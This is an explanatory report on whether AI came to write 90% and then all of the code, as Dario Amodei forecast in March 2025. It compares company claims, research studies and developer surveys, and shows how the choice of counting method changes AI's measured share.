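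The third and fourth steps depend on what counts as a software engineer's job. Patel remarked that an engineer like Amodei also writes long memos about his grand vision. Amodei answered that such memos were the company's work, not the engineer's, although he accepted design documents as part of the job. A forecaster who assigns more work to the company leaves less engineering for AI to do, so AI can do all of it sooner.

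### Lines and productivity

Amodei drew up the scale in reply to an objection from Patel. When Amodei said that AI was "almost there" for software engineering, Patel asked by what measure. Patel pointed out that compilers already write all the lines, and that the number of lines AI writes is different from the gain in productivity. Amodei agreed and called AI writing 90% of lines "a very weak criterion".

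Later in the interview, he guessed that coding models were giving "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20%" overall speed-up, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. By his own account, AI had already written 90% of the lines at Anthropic by then. He seems to have been estimating the progress of an AI company as a whole, which also depends on things like chips and training time, so individual engineers could have gained more. Even so, 15-20% is far below the tenfold gain that "90% of the code" suggests to many people.

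Patel raised two more objections. He asked where all the new programs were if AI made programmers so productive, and how Amodei could trust people's feeling of being productive when METR's study had found that experienced developers felt faster with AI but got less done. To the first, Amodei replied that adoption is fast but not instant, since a large company has to get through legal and security checks, change permissions and retrain people. To the second, he gave an insider's judgement rather than a measurement, saying that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself and could see the gains in its model launches. Patel answered that the leading labs kept overtaking one another every few months, which he would not expect if the lab with the best coding model had a large advantage. Amodei thought the advantage was real but had only recently grown big enough to notice.

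An older forecast had raised the same difficulty. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that within three years, people would find it hard to tell a model from a generally well-educated human over an hour's conversation. Patel now said this had come true but he felt unsatisfied, because he had assumed such a model would also automate large parts of white-collar work.

### Other forecasters, fast and slow

On Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could act as "a sort of mid-level engineer" and write code, though it would be very expensive to run at first (Fortune, 2025). On a strict reading, this went further than Amodei's forecast two months later, because a mid-level engineer does much more than write code.

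Zuckerberg was more specific in *Mark Zuckerberg – Meta's AGI Plan* (2025), an interview with Patel dated 29 April 2025. He guessed that in 12 to 18 months, or between 29 April and 29 October 2026, AI would write "most of the code that's going towards these efforts", meaning Meta's work on internal AI agents. He described a system that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems and writes better code than a very good member of the team. This is coding in the broad sense, and he said he didn't mean autocomplete. "Most" is a lower threshold than 90%, but he set a higher standard for quality. Engadget's headline, *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code*, extended the claim from those efforts to the whole company.

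Matt Garman, head of Amazon's cloud business, said in mid-2024 that in 24 months "it's possible that most developers are not coding". In the full sentence, which Windows Central quotes, he qualified the date with "or some amount of time" and said he couldn't predict exactly when, so mid-2026 was not a firm deadline.

In February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, expected everyone to be writing code and doing a product manager's job by the end of the year, and the title "software engineer" to "start to go away" in favour of "builder". Nolan (2026) reported that by late January Cherny had written no code himself for more than two months. He repeated the forecast to Platformer some months later, but also expected a hundred times more engineers, if the word includes everyone who uses agents to write code. Even a small decline in the title's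 use could count as "starting" to go away, and companies can rename jobs without automating anything.

Others expected slower change. Speaking beside Amodei at Davos, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, kept to his earlier estimate of a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. He did not contradict Amodei on software, and thought coding was easier to automate than most science because a computer can check the result. Greenblatt had expected the 90% forecast to fail. In October 2025 he gave a median date of around the start of 2032 for the full automation of research engineering, a demanding form of software engineering, at the leading AI company. He thought it could plausibly happen before 2029.

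The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a date in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026). They divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering, and argue that AI compresses only executing and that better models alone will not automate the other two. This is the clearest disagreement with Amodei, who expects AI to take over the remaining parts one by one.

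On 6 December 2026, Amodei's Davos window had about six weeks left and Cherny's forecast less than four.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Deadline | What AI would automate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garman | mid-2024 | It is possible that most developers are not coding | mid-2026, "or some amount of time" | Coding |
| Zuckerberg | January 2025 | Probably an AI that is "a sort of mid-level engineer" | 31 December 2025 | A mid-level engineer's work, at least the coding |
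| Amodei | 11 March 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code | 11 June to 11 September 2025 | Coding; people still specify and design |
| Amodei | 11 March 2025 | AI may write essentially all of the code | 11 March 2026 | Coding; people still specify and design |
| Zuckerberg | 29 April 2025 | AI writes most of the code for Meta's work on AI agents | 29 April to 29 October 2026 | Coding in the broad sense |
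| Greenblatt | October 2025 | Full automation at the leading AI company | Median around the start of 2032 | Research engineering |
| Amodei | 20 January 2026 | AI might do most, maybe all, of what software engineers do | 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027 | Software engineering, end to end |
| Hassabis | 20 January 2026 | 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities | End of the decade | All cognitive work, in principle |
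| Amodei | February 2026 | AI does end-to-end coding in one or two years | February 2027 to February 2028 | End-to-end coding |
| Cherny | February 2026 | The title "software engineer" starts to go away | 31 December 2026 | Coding; the job becomes "builder" |
| Amodei | 24 February 2026 | Coding first, software engineering later | None | Both, in that order |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | June 2026 | AI will not replace software engineers | None | Only the middle part, executing |

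## How much code does AI write, and how is the share counted?

Amodei's "90% of the code" is a fraction, and so are most of the figures that companies and researchers have published since 2024 on how much code AI writes:

*AI share of code = code attributed to AI ÷ all the code counted*

The share of code written by AI depends on how both the AI-written code and the total are counted. Whoever measures it has to choose a unit, such as characters, lines, functions or commits, and when to count. They also have to decide how to classify model-written code that a person has changed, and whether to include code that no person would have typed or that nobody means to keep. Different choices can change the share by more than 20 percentage points for the same work.

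### One week's code, counted four ways

Suppose that in one week at the company with the export button, AI writes 2,500 lines that are merged into the program's main version. It also writes 5,000 lines of scripts that somebody runs once and throws away, such as one that counts customers with a comma in their name. An engineer writes 500 merged lines by hand. A conventional tool generates another 500 merged lines of routine code for fetching records from the company's database, based on the database's layout. Such tools follow fixed rules and are much older than language models, so their output is neither AI's work nor the engineer's.

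| What goes into the count | AI's lines | All lines | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines | 2,500 | 3,500 | 71% |
| Merged lines, without the tool's | 2,500 | 3,000 | 83% |
| Merged lines and scripts | 7,500 | 8,500 | 88% |
| Merged lines and scripts, without the tool's | 7,500 | 8,000 | 94% |

All four figures are accurate, but only the last would meet a forecast of 90%. Leaving out the tool's lines makes sense if the question is how much typing AI has taken over from people, because no person would have typed them. It is less clear whether to count the scripts. Writing them is real programming, and without AI the engineer would have written some of them herself, but she would hardly have written 5,000 lines in a week. Counting them all raises AI's share from 83% to 94%, even though the scripts will be gone by Friday.

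A high share also doesn't mean that people write less code. If the engineer wrote 500 lines a week before she had AI, she still writes the same amount, and AI's lines are added to hers. Where AI has raised the total number of lines, part of its share comes from this additional code rather than from replacing code that people used to write.

### Units, stages and edits

The unit matters because people and agents divide up their work differently. Suppose AI's 2,500 merged lines arrive in ten commits and the engineer's 500 in fifteen, because she mostly makes small corrections. If we leave out the tool, AI has 83% of the lines but 40% of the commits. Real projects seem to follow a similar pattern. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) studied 128,018 projects on GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's open-source software, and found that commits made with an agent's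 help were larger than those people made alone. Counting functions, the named blocks of code that each do one job, skews the share in a different way, because a two-line function counts as much as a 200-line one.

AI-written code can also be counted when a model suggests it, when a developer accepts it, when a project merges it, or a year later, if it is still there. Robbes and colleagues cite figures for CodeCompose, an older assistant at Meta. Developers accepted 22% of its suggestions, and it produced 8% of the company's code. The first figure is a share of the tool's suggestions and the second is a share of all the code Meta's developers produced, so one can't be used in place of the other.

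Changes to code after it is merged affect AI's share less than one might expect. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, collected about 110,000 open-source pull requests from the summer of 2025 and found that projects later changed agents' code more than people's. Suppose, using invented numbers that are unfavorable to AI, that 60% of AI's merged lines and 80% of the engineer's survive after six months. That leaves 1,500 lines by AI and 400 by the engineer, so AI's share falls only from 83% to 79%, because it wrote so much more to begin with. Often another agent will have written the replacement lines, in which case the share may not fall at all.

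Whether the count covers new code or the whole program makes a much bigger difference. If the company started the year with 300,000 lines and adds 3,500 in each of 50 weeks, it ends the year with 475,000, of which AI has written 125,000. That is 71% of the year's new code but only 26% of the program. The company figures that people quote most often are for new code, so a reader who takes "75% of the code" to mean the software now running in the company's data centres will greatly overestimate AI's share.

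Edits also complicate the count. Version-control software records a project's history and can show who last changed each line. A count based on that record credits an engineer with a whole line of AI-written code if she corrects one word, and credits an agent with her lines if it tidies their spacing. Such corrections are common. Popescu and colleagues cite a study of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, in which projects merged nearly 55% without revision. The rest either needed changes or were never merged, and the changes could have come from a person or from the agent after a reviewer complained.

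### Characters in the editor

With autocomplete, the count was fairly easy to automate, because editing software can log every character a developer types and every suggestion she accepts. In June 2024, Google described its method on its research blog. It divided the number of characters developers accepted from AI suggestions by the total number they accepted or typed, excluding pasted text. By this measure, AI supplied about half of the characters.

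The method's weakness is that it counts accepted characters even if the developer later deletes them. Suppose a developer accepts a suggestion of 100 characters, deletes 60 of them and types 60 others. Google's formula credits AI with 100 out of 160 characters, or 63%, although AI wrote only 40 of the 100 that remain. Developers who use autocomplete do this all the time, because fixing a nearly correct suggestion is often quicker than writing the code from scratch. Leaving out pasted text can also inflate AI's share, because code that a developer copies from another file isn't counted at all.

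Windsurf, which makes an AI code editor, addressed the first problem with a measure it called "percentage of code written". It counted only new code that persisted, and divided the bytes (roughly, characters) from accepted AI output by the sum of those bytes and the ones the developer had typed. In the case above, AI's share would be 40%. The measure still covered only what happened inside Windsurf's own editor, and Windsurf has a commercial interest in a high number. Like every method here, it also gave a byte of routine set-up code the same weight as a byte of the program's main calculation. This overstates the contribution of autocomplete tools in particular, because they are best at completing predictable code.

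### What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI report

In October 2024, four months after the blog post, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (McKenna, 2024, *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*). In the same sentence, which The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* quotes in full, he added that engineers then reviewed and accepted the code. His figure was about half the share in the blog post, probably because the two had different denominators. "All new code" can include pasted and machine-generated text, which the blog post's count of characters left out.

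The figure then rose to 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives a starting figure of about 30% in 2025, which is consistent with Semafor's figures if it refers to earlier in the year. Pichai again described the code as "approved by engineers", which means that engineers reviewed it but doesn't show how much of it they had rewritten before approving it.

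Google's figures, which rise from 25% to 75%, may not measure the same thing throughout. By April 2026 Pichai was calling the company's work "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of agents. Counting accepted characters suits autocomplete, where a developer accepts or rejects each suggestion, but an agent can write a dozen files before anybody looks at them. Google must have either changed its method or extended the old one to cover agents. The share has almost certainly risen, but it is unclear exactly how much.

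In October 2026, the host of the *Big Technology Podcast* asked Pichai to update the old 25% figure. Pichai called the figure "meaningless" because "every part of code we now touch is influenced by AI deeply", according to *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026). *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) adds that Google now tracks productivity and quality instead. As an example, Pichai said that *rollbacks*, in which engineers undo a change after it has gone in, had fallen by a third in the four weeks since Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model.

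Pichai's answer is compatible with a share close to 100%, but it gives no figure. Code that AI has influenced includes code that a person typed after asking a chatbot for advice, and if AI now wrote practically every line, Pichai could have said so. The claimed fall in rollbacks concerns the quality of all changes over a single month, whoever wrote them. Google's latest figure is therefore still the 75% from April 2026, which is probably out of date.

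Microsoft's latest company-wide figure seems to be from April 2025, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI was generating about 30% of the company's code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). Google and Anthropic both reported large increases over the following year, so the 30% is a poor guide to Microsoft's share in December 2026. Salesforce gave a figure similar to Microsoft's.

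OpenAI appears never to have published a share for the whole company. People instead cite a post by one of its researchers, who writes under the name Roon and said that AI did 100% of his coding. The post is good evidence about his own work, but not about the whole company's. A collection of such posts would overstate the share even if they were all true, because people who have stopped writing code by hand have more reason to announce it than those who still do.

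Semafor also reports that Meta was aiming for levels similar to Google's by mid-2026, but Meta's target was a share of engineers, not of code. It wanted 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they committed. If every engineer committed the same amount, Meta could have reached that target with AI involved in as little as 49% of its code (0.65 × 0.75). "Using AI for" code is also a looser test than having AI write it.

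### "Pretty much 100%" and "more than 80%" at Anthropic

Anthropic has explained its count more fully than the other companies. Its *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase at more than 80% as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The share is the percentage of lines merged to *production* (the code that runs the company's live products and systems) that Anthropic can attribute to Claude.

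A footnote compares the 80% with the "90% or more" that Anthropic's leaders have given in public, which also counts scripts and experimental code. It gives two more reasons to think the 80% is conservative: the system that attributes lines to Claude misses some that Claude wrote, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include auto-generated code and other material that no person wrote by hand. In the invented week, the same choices about counting scripts and leaving out generated lines raised AI's share from 71% of merged lines to 94%.

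In late January 2026, four months before that May figure, Cherny said that he no longer wrote any code himself and had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. According to Nolan, he put the share for Anthropic as a whole at "pretty much 100%". AI's share is very unlikely to have fallen by as much as a fifth between then and May, as the two figures suggest, because the models were improving and engineers were handing over more work. The footnote offers a better explanation for the difference.

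Suppose Anthropic's system attributes 800 of 1,000 merged lines to Claude. The other 200 could include lines that people wrote, lines that Claude wrote but the system missed, and lines from conventional tools. If the system missed 100, tools generated 80 and people wrote 20, then Claude wrote 900 of the 920 lines that came from a person or a model. That is 98%, which most people would accept as "pretty much 100%". If people wrote all 200, Claude's share is 80%, whether or not tool-generated lines are counted. Anthropic has not published the breakdown, so its figure is compatible with both cases and anything in between. Including scripts would raise the share further.

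Cherny may also have been counting engineers rather than lines of code. If nine in ten engineers no longer type any code, someone who works with them would naturally say "pretty much 100%", even if the tenth still writes a good deal by hand.

Both statements can therefore be true, but the evidence from January favours the lower one. In Nolan's article, an Anthropic spokesperson put the figure at 70% to 90% company-wide and about 90% for Claude Code, the product whose team Cherny leads. A range that wide suggests that either the teams differed a lot or the company counted in several ways, and even its top end is well below 100%. Cherny's phrase is probably a loose description of how the engineers around him worked.

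All of these figures come from companies that sell coding models. There is some reason to trust Anthropic's published number, because it is lower than the one its own leaders had been using and Anthropic explained why. The evidence that the share rose is stronger than the evidence for its exact level. If Anthropic counted in roughly the same way throughout, gaps in attribution and auto-generated lines cannot explain a rise from a few per cent to more than 80% in fifteen months.

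### Detecting AI's code from outside

Researchers without access to a company's records can study public code, where they have two main ways of recognising AI's work. One is by its style. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program, called a classifier, to tell Python functions written by AI from those written by people.

The human examples were mostly functions from 2018, before capable code models existed. For the AI versions, one language model described each function in English and a second wrote a new function from the description. The classifier then had to tell apart functions that did the same job and differed mainly in how they were written. On functions it had not seen before, it scored 0.964, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one AI function and one human function at random, it would rate the AI one as more likely to be AI-written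 about 96% of the time.

Daniotti and colleagues applied it to 31 million functions from public projects on GitHub. They estimated that by December 2024, AI was writing 30.1% of Python functions by contributors in the United States. Germany (24.3%), France (23.2%) and India (21.6%) came next, followed by Russia (15.4%) and China (11.7%). The researchers warn that the Chinese figure may be distorted, because many programmers there use a different site, Gitee. The version in the journal *Science* gives the American figure as 29%, according to Nolan. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code and the most experienced users for 28%.

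These results are out of date, since the data end two months before Claude Code appeared. They cover only open-source code in one language, and a function that AI drafted and a person reworked has to be counted as either AI-written or human-written. Daniotti and colleagues found their estimate "remarkably similar" to the claims of Microsoft and Google. That agreement is weak evidence, because the companies were counting different code by different methods, and Google's own two figures from 2024 were a quarter and a half.

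Classifiers also become less useful as AI's share grows. Suppose one correctly flags 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If AI's true share is 30%, the raw count is 30.5%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the true share is 90%, the raw count is only 81.5%. Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates, but those rates can change because newer models write differently from the ones the classifier was trained on, and people pick up habits from the AI code they read. A classifier from 2024 would therefore not be a reliable way to check a forecast of 90% in 2026.

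The other way to count is to look for traces that agents leave, as Popescu and colleagues did in pull requests. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot agent usually put their changes on a branch, a separate line of work, whose name starts with "codex/" or "copilot/". Google's Jules and the agent Devin have their own GitHub accounts, and Claude Code normally adds a line naming itself as co-author. Codex alone accounted for about 1.1 million pull requests between June and August 2025. Popescu and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that agents produced about 10% of all public pull requests on GitHub.

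That 10% is a share of proposals, many of which were never merged, and most of the agents' work was in projects that few people follow. Counting traces can miss AI-written code, because developers can switch traces off in the agent's settings, and autocomplete and code copied from a chat window leave none. It can also overcount AI-written code, because one co-author line labels an entire commit, including any part a person wrote.

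Robbes and colleagues also looked for traces in commits, as well as in project files such as the instruction files developers write for their agents. They estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% of the projects in their sample had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. Comparing this with the 30.1% from December 2024 doesn't show whether AI's share of code has changed, because the later study counts projects. A project with a single instruction file counts the same as one in which agents write everything, so if a quarter of projects have adopted agents, AI's share of the code could be 2% or 20%.

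### Asking developers

Surveys can cover private code that outside researchers never see, but they rely on people's impressions. Between May and July 2026, the toolmaker JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers around the world what percentage of the code they had produced for work in the last month fell into each of three groups. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* reports averages of about 47% fully generated by agents, 38% written by the developer with some AI assistance, and 27% written by the developer without any.

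The averages add up to 112%. Respondents chose from ranges such as 21–40%, JetBrains replaced each range with its midpoint, and a person's three answers did not have to total 100%. JetBrains removed only the most extreme combinations, such as those whose lowest possible total was above 150%. Scaling the averages down to total 100% gives roughly 42% for agents, 34% for assisted code and 24% for unassisted code. The AI share is therefore roughly 76% if assisted code counts as AI's and 42% if it doesn't, both below 90%.

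The share also varies widely between developers. About 22% said agents had generated more than 80% of their code, and one in five wrote no code without AI's help. JetBrains sorted respondents into three groups by their habits. On average, agents wrote 84% of the code for agentic coders (31% of respondents), 40% for AI-assisted coders (47%), and about 10% for manual coders (23%).

The share also varies by tool, language and region. Among developers who mainly used Codex, 42% had agents write more than 80% of their code, compared with 32% of those who mainly used Claude Code. Agents' average share was 54–55% for developers working mainly in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, while those working in C and C++, which are common in operating systems and devices, wrote 38% of their code entirely by hand. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32–35% of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code,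 about twice the proportion in Europe. Eighteen months earlier, China had come last of six countries in the study by Daniotti and colleagues. It may have caught up very fast, or the two methods may cover different groups of Chinese programmers.

An average over developers also differs from a share of the world's code, because it gives everyone equal weight however much they produce. If JetBrains' agentic coders each produced three times as much code as the others, agents' share of all the code in the survey would be about 61% instead of 47%. Heavy users of agents probably do produce more, so 47% probably understates agents' share of lines. Developers' memories could also make the estimate too high or too low. Few people count lines, and someone who spent an afternoon correcting an agent's work may remember the result as mostly their own.

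In an earlier survey by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). That is close to JetBrains' result for agents alone, but the 76% is a better comparison because Sonar's question combined generated and assisted code. Some of the difference will be due to real growth, and some to the word "significantly", which JetBrains did not use. EconoTimes concludes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, and these surveys do not measure it either.

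The table lists the published shares in order of date. The rows most alike in method are Anthropic's two counts of merged lines.

| AI share | Population | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | Characters that Google's developers typed or accepted | June 2024 | Accepted characters ÷ accepted plus typed |
| More than 25% | New code at Google | October 2024 | Company statement (McKenna) |
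| 30.1% (29% in *Science*) | Python functions by US contributors on GitHub | December 2024 | Classifier (Daniotti and colleagues) |
| Low single digits | Code merged at Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Lines attributed to Claude (Anthropic) |
| About 30% | Code at Microsoft | April 2025 | Chief executive's statement (Nolan) |
| About 10% | Public pull requests on GitHub | 2025 | Agents' traces (Popescu and colleagues) |
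| "70, 80, 90%" | Code at Anthropic | September 2025 | Amodei's statement |
| 50% | New code at Google | Autumn 2025 | Company statement (Semafor) |
| 42%, including "significantly assisted" | Code contributed by 1,149 respondents to Sonar | 2025 | Developers' estimates (EconoTimes) |
| "Pretty much 100%" | Code at Anthropic | January 2026 | Cherny's statement (Nolan) |
| 70–90% | Code at Anthropic | January 2026 | Spokesperson's statement (Nolan) |
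| 22.20–28.66% of projects, not of code | 128,018 projects on GitHub | February 2026 | Agents' traces (Robbes and colleagues) |
| 75% | New code at Google | April 2026 | Company statement (Semafor) |
| More than 80% | Lines merged to production at Anthropic | May 2026 | Lines attributed to Claude (Anthropic) |
| 90% or more | Code at Anthropic, with scripts and experiments | Cited alongside the May 2026 count | Leaders' estimates (Anthropic) |
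| About 47% by agents alone | Work code of over 15,000 professional developers | May–July 2026 | Developers' estimates (JetBrains) |

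## Did AI write 90% and then all of the code on schedule?

By September 2025, the later deadline for the 90% forecast, AI was writing about 90% of the code on some teams at Anthropic, but not across the whole company and certainly not worldwide. A year later, it was writing more than 90% of the code across Anthropic. Nobody has counted the world's code well enough to say whether AI writes 90% of it now.

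The table shows how accurate the 90% forecast was in September 2025, in March 2026 (when the twelve months ran out), and on 6 December 2026. "All useful code" means merged lines plus scripts and experiments that did a job for someone but were never merged into a project's main version.

| Whose code | Count | September 2025 | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world's | Merged lines | No | Probably no | Data missing |
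| The world's | All useful code | Probably no | Data missing | Data missing |
| Professional developers' | Merged lines | No | Probably no | Probably no |
| Professional developers' | All useful code | Probably no | Probably no | Probably no |
| Anthropic's | Merged lines | No | Probably no, but close | Yes |
| Anthropic's | All useful code | Possibly | Probably yes | Yes |
| Some teams' | Merged lines | Yes, roughly | Yes | Yes |
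| Some teams' | All useful code | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The verdict at six months

A few days before the six months ran out, the technology news site The Information published a column titled "Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out". The site's reporters had asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and, citing industry surveys, estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20–25% of the code that reached production.

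A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, so the column also quoted Rahul Sonwalkar, founder of the startup Julius AI. He said he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of *frontend* code, the part of a program that users see and click on. He thought the share was much lower for *backend* code, which does the work users don't see. For the invoice company, the export button is frontend, and the code that collects the invoices and builds the file is backend. Sonwalkar's test was also looser than Amodei's because it counted first drafts, and a person may rewrite much of a first draft.

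These figures are all estimates, not measurements. But the estimates for code in general were so far below 90% that even if they were off by a lot, the forecast would still be wrong, both for professional developers and worldwide.

### Whose code he meant

Amodei defended the forecast to Patel, saying that it had come true at Anthropic and for many users of its models, and that people had mistaken it for a forecast that companies would need 90% fewer engineers.

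He is right that some people took the forecast to be about jobs. Fortune (2025) reported in the week of the talk that the prediction "could kill thousands of jobs in software development". But this doesn't answer critics such as The Information's reporters in September and Greenblatt in October, who judged the forecast by the share of code AI wrote.

The other defence works only if the forecast was about particular companies, and the original sentence named none. The words "what we are finding" introduce it in the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, but they don't limit it to Anthropic, because "we" only identifies who made the finding.

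The forecast was most likely about code in general. Froman had asked what AI would do to everyone's work, and Amodei went on to say that AI would eventually do everything people can do "in every industry". His defence of the forecast in October 2025 also supports this broad reading, because if he had meant only Anthropic's code, he would have had no reason to mention other companies that Anthropic worked with. On this reading, the forecast missed its deadline by a wide margin.

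### Greenblatt's assessment of Anthropic

In his October 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt judged the forecast only by whether it held at Anthropic, the reading more favorable to Amodei. He thought it would also be reasonable to judge it across all professional software engineering, where it would look "substantially worse".

He counts code written at Anthropic for the sort of work its employees sometimes do or might otherwise have done, probably as measured by what they commit to the relevant code repositories. He excludes code that models produce as exercises during their own training, and data that a program generates in bulk to train other models. He probably also excludes one-off scripts that nobody merges.

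The definition is generous in that it counts code nobody would have written without AI, provided it is the kind of code a person might have written. Greenblatt's example is a web page for viewing the results of an experiment. If an engineer has Claude build twenty such pages where she would once have built one by hand, AI's share rises, and Greenblatt would accept that.

The hardest case was the practice environments in which AI companies train their models, because building one can be ordinary engineering or mass production. Greenblatt counted the code if Claude developed an environment that an employee might plausibly have built, but not if it generated thousands from a template. He thought the forecast was easiest to judge by leaving out the teams that build environments and counting only merged code.

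By that standard he reached three estimates:

- On a minority of teams, AI wrote around 90% of merged lines.
- Across the whole company, the average was "more like 50%".
- With all code that was at all useful, including scripts that somebody runs once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, though it was hard to measure and depended on exactly what one included.

Greenblatt concluded that the forecast was "probably false in a straightforward sense". He criticized Amodei more for telling Benioff that it was "absolutely true" than for making it. Amodei's remark about "many teams" a moment later did not clearly correct the claim, and Greenblatt didn't blame journalists for reporting the first version. He thought Amodei had an incentive to make his forecast look right and AI progress look fast, and that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand figures.

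Greenblatt's figures were also estimates, based on Amodei's public remarks, private conversations with Anthropic employees and other sources he did not name. One employee had told a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, a claim Greenblatt came to think was plainly false. An outsider's estimate of 50% could easily be off by ten or fifteen percentage points, but it would have to be forty points too low for the forecast to have come true on merged lines. Amodei's statement of "70, 80, 90%" in September suggests that he did not have a precise count either.

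Greenblatt also guessed that the forecast would come true, under a reasonable definition, in 9 to 15 months instead of 3 to 6. The comparison implies that he was counting from the original talk, which gives a range of December 2025 to June 2026.

### When Anthropic passed 90%

Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to publish the share of its code written by AI in an official document and to explain how it measured that share. The company did something close to that the following year, reporting that Claude had written more than 80% of merged lines as of May 2026. That was fourteen months after the forecast and about a month before the end of Greenblatt's range. Taken at face value, the figure suggests that even he had been slightly too optimistic.

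The true share was probably higher, because Anthropic's count has gaps. Another figure from the same publication gives a rough idea of how much higher. Anthropic reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when Claude's share was still tiny.

Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all of them her own, and 800 a day in the spring of 2026. If Anthropic attributed 640 of the 800 to Claude, 160 remain. She is unlikely to have typed all 160, because many of her colleagues had nearly stopped typing code by 2026, and she would have been typing about 60% more than in 2024. If she typed 70 lines a day, Claude wrote at least 90% of the code that came from either of them (640 of 710 lines). If she typed 50, its share was at least 93%.

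This calculation is rough, because a typical engineer may differ from the average, and the share is that high only if it excludes lines generated by tools. But it suggests that Anthropic crossed the threshold at about the time Greenblatt expected, or a little before.

There is a clearer figure for September 2026, the eighteenth month after the forecast. Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to its code that month, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus, so the statement deserves more trust than a remark on a podcast.

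"Contributions" is a vaguer unit than merged lines, and might mean commits. If so, Claude's share of lines was probably even higher, since agents' commits tend to be larger than people's.

According to the prospectus, the average volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was also more than 45 times the 2024 level. A rise from 8 times to 45 in one quarter is hard to believe unless the two figures measure different things. The earlier figure described the "typical" engineer, and a few engineers who each run large numbers of agents could raise the average far above the typical engineer's output. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) has "45 times greater productivity" in its headline, but its text includes Anthropic's statement that the figure measures volume and not an equal gain in productivity.

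By September 2026, the forecast had come true for Anthropic's code by any likely way of counting. Whether it had come true by March 2026 is less certain. A spokesperson put AI's share at 70–90% in January, and the figure for May was above 80%, so AI probably wrote between 80% and 90% of merged lines in March. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more when scripts and experiments are included, so the forecast had probably come true by March for all useful code.

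### Professional developers and the world

The best evidence for professional developers is the JetBrains survey from the summer of 2026, in which they said that agents alone had generated about 47% of their code. The headline of Cross (2026), *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, presents this average over developers as if it were a share of the world's code. The article also reports that 90% of developers used coding agents every week. This figure isn't comparable to Amodei's 90%, because a developer who has an agent write a single test each week counts as a weekly user.

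Giving heavy users more weight would raise the 47%, but probably not to 90%. The group that relied most on agents averaged 84%, so even if it had produced nearly all the code in the survey, the overall share would probably have been in the eighties. The share could exceed 90% if the group's most productive people also left nearly everything to agents. Counting assisted code as AI's would also raise the share, though Amodei spoke of AI *writing* the code. JetBrains asked about all code produced for work, which is closer to "all useful code" than to merged lines.

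The survey ended in July, and agents have spread quickly in 2026. They started more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual report, as cited in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). The answer "probably no" is therefore less certain for December than for July.

Those pull requests and a count of commits are also some of the best evidence on the world's code, and the commits point to a much higher share for AI. Anthropic notes that GitHub received about one billion commits in 2025 and about 275 million a week by mid-2026, or roughly 14 billion a year. People cannot have become fourteen times as fast by hand, and if they were still making a billion commits a year without AI, then AI and other automated systems were making the remaining 13 billion, or 93%.

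The two figures can both be right. A pull request opened by a person would not count as started by an agent, even if an agent wrote the code in it, and people working alone on hobby projects often commit changes without opening a pull request. Neither figure measures the share of lines AI wrote, since a commit can hold one line or a thousand, and some commits come from simple programs that save data on a schedule. AI may well write more than 90% of the new code on GitHub by now, but these figures can't establish that. AI's share of useful code is even harder to know, because nobody can say how many of the 14 billion commits were needed.

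### The forecast that AI "may" write all of it

Amodei's twelve-month forecast has to be graded differently, because he said only that AI *may* be writing essentially all code by March 2026, and a single outcome cannot refute a claim that something may happen. Testing a forecaster's use of "may" takes many forecasts, and this is only one. If someone makes fifty such forecasts and two come true, listeners can conclude that her "may" means about 4%.

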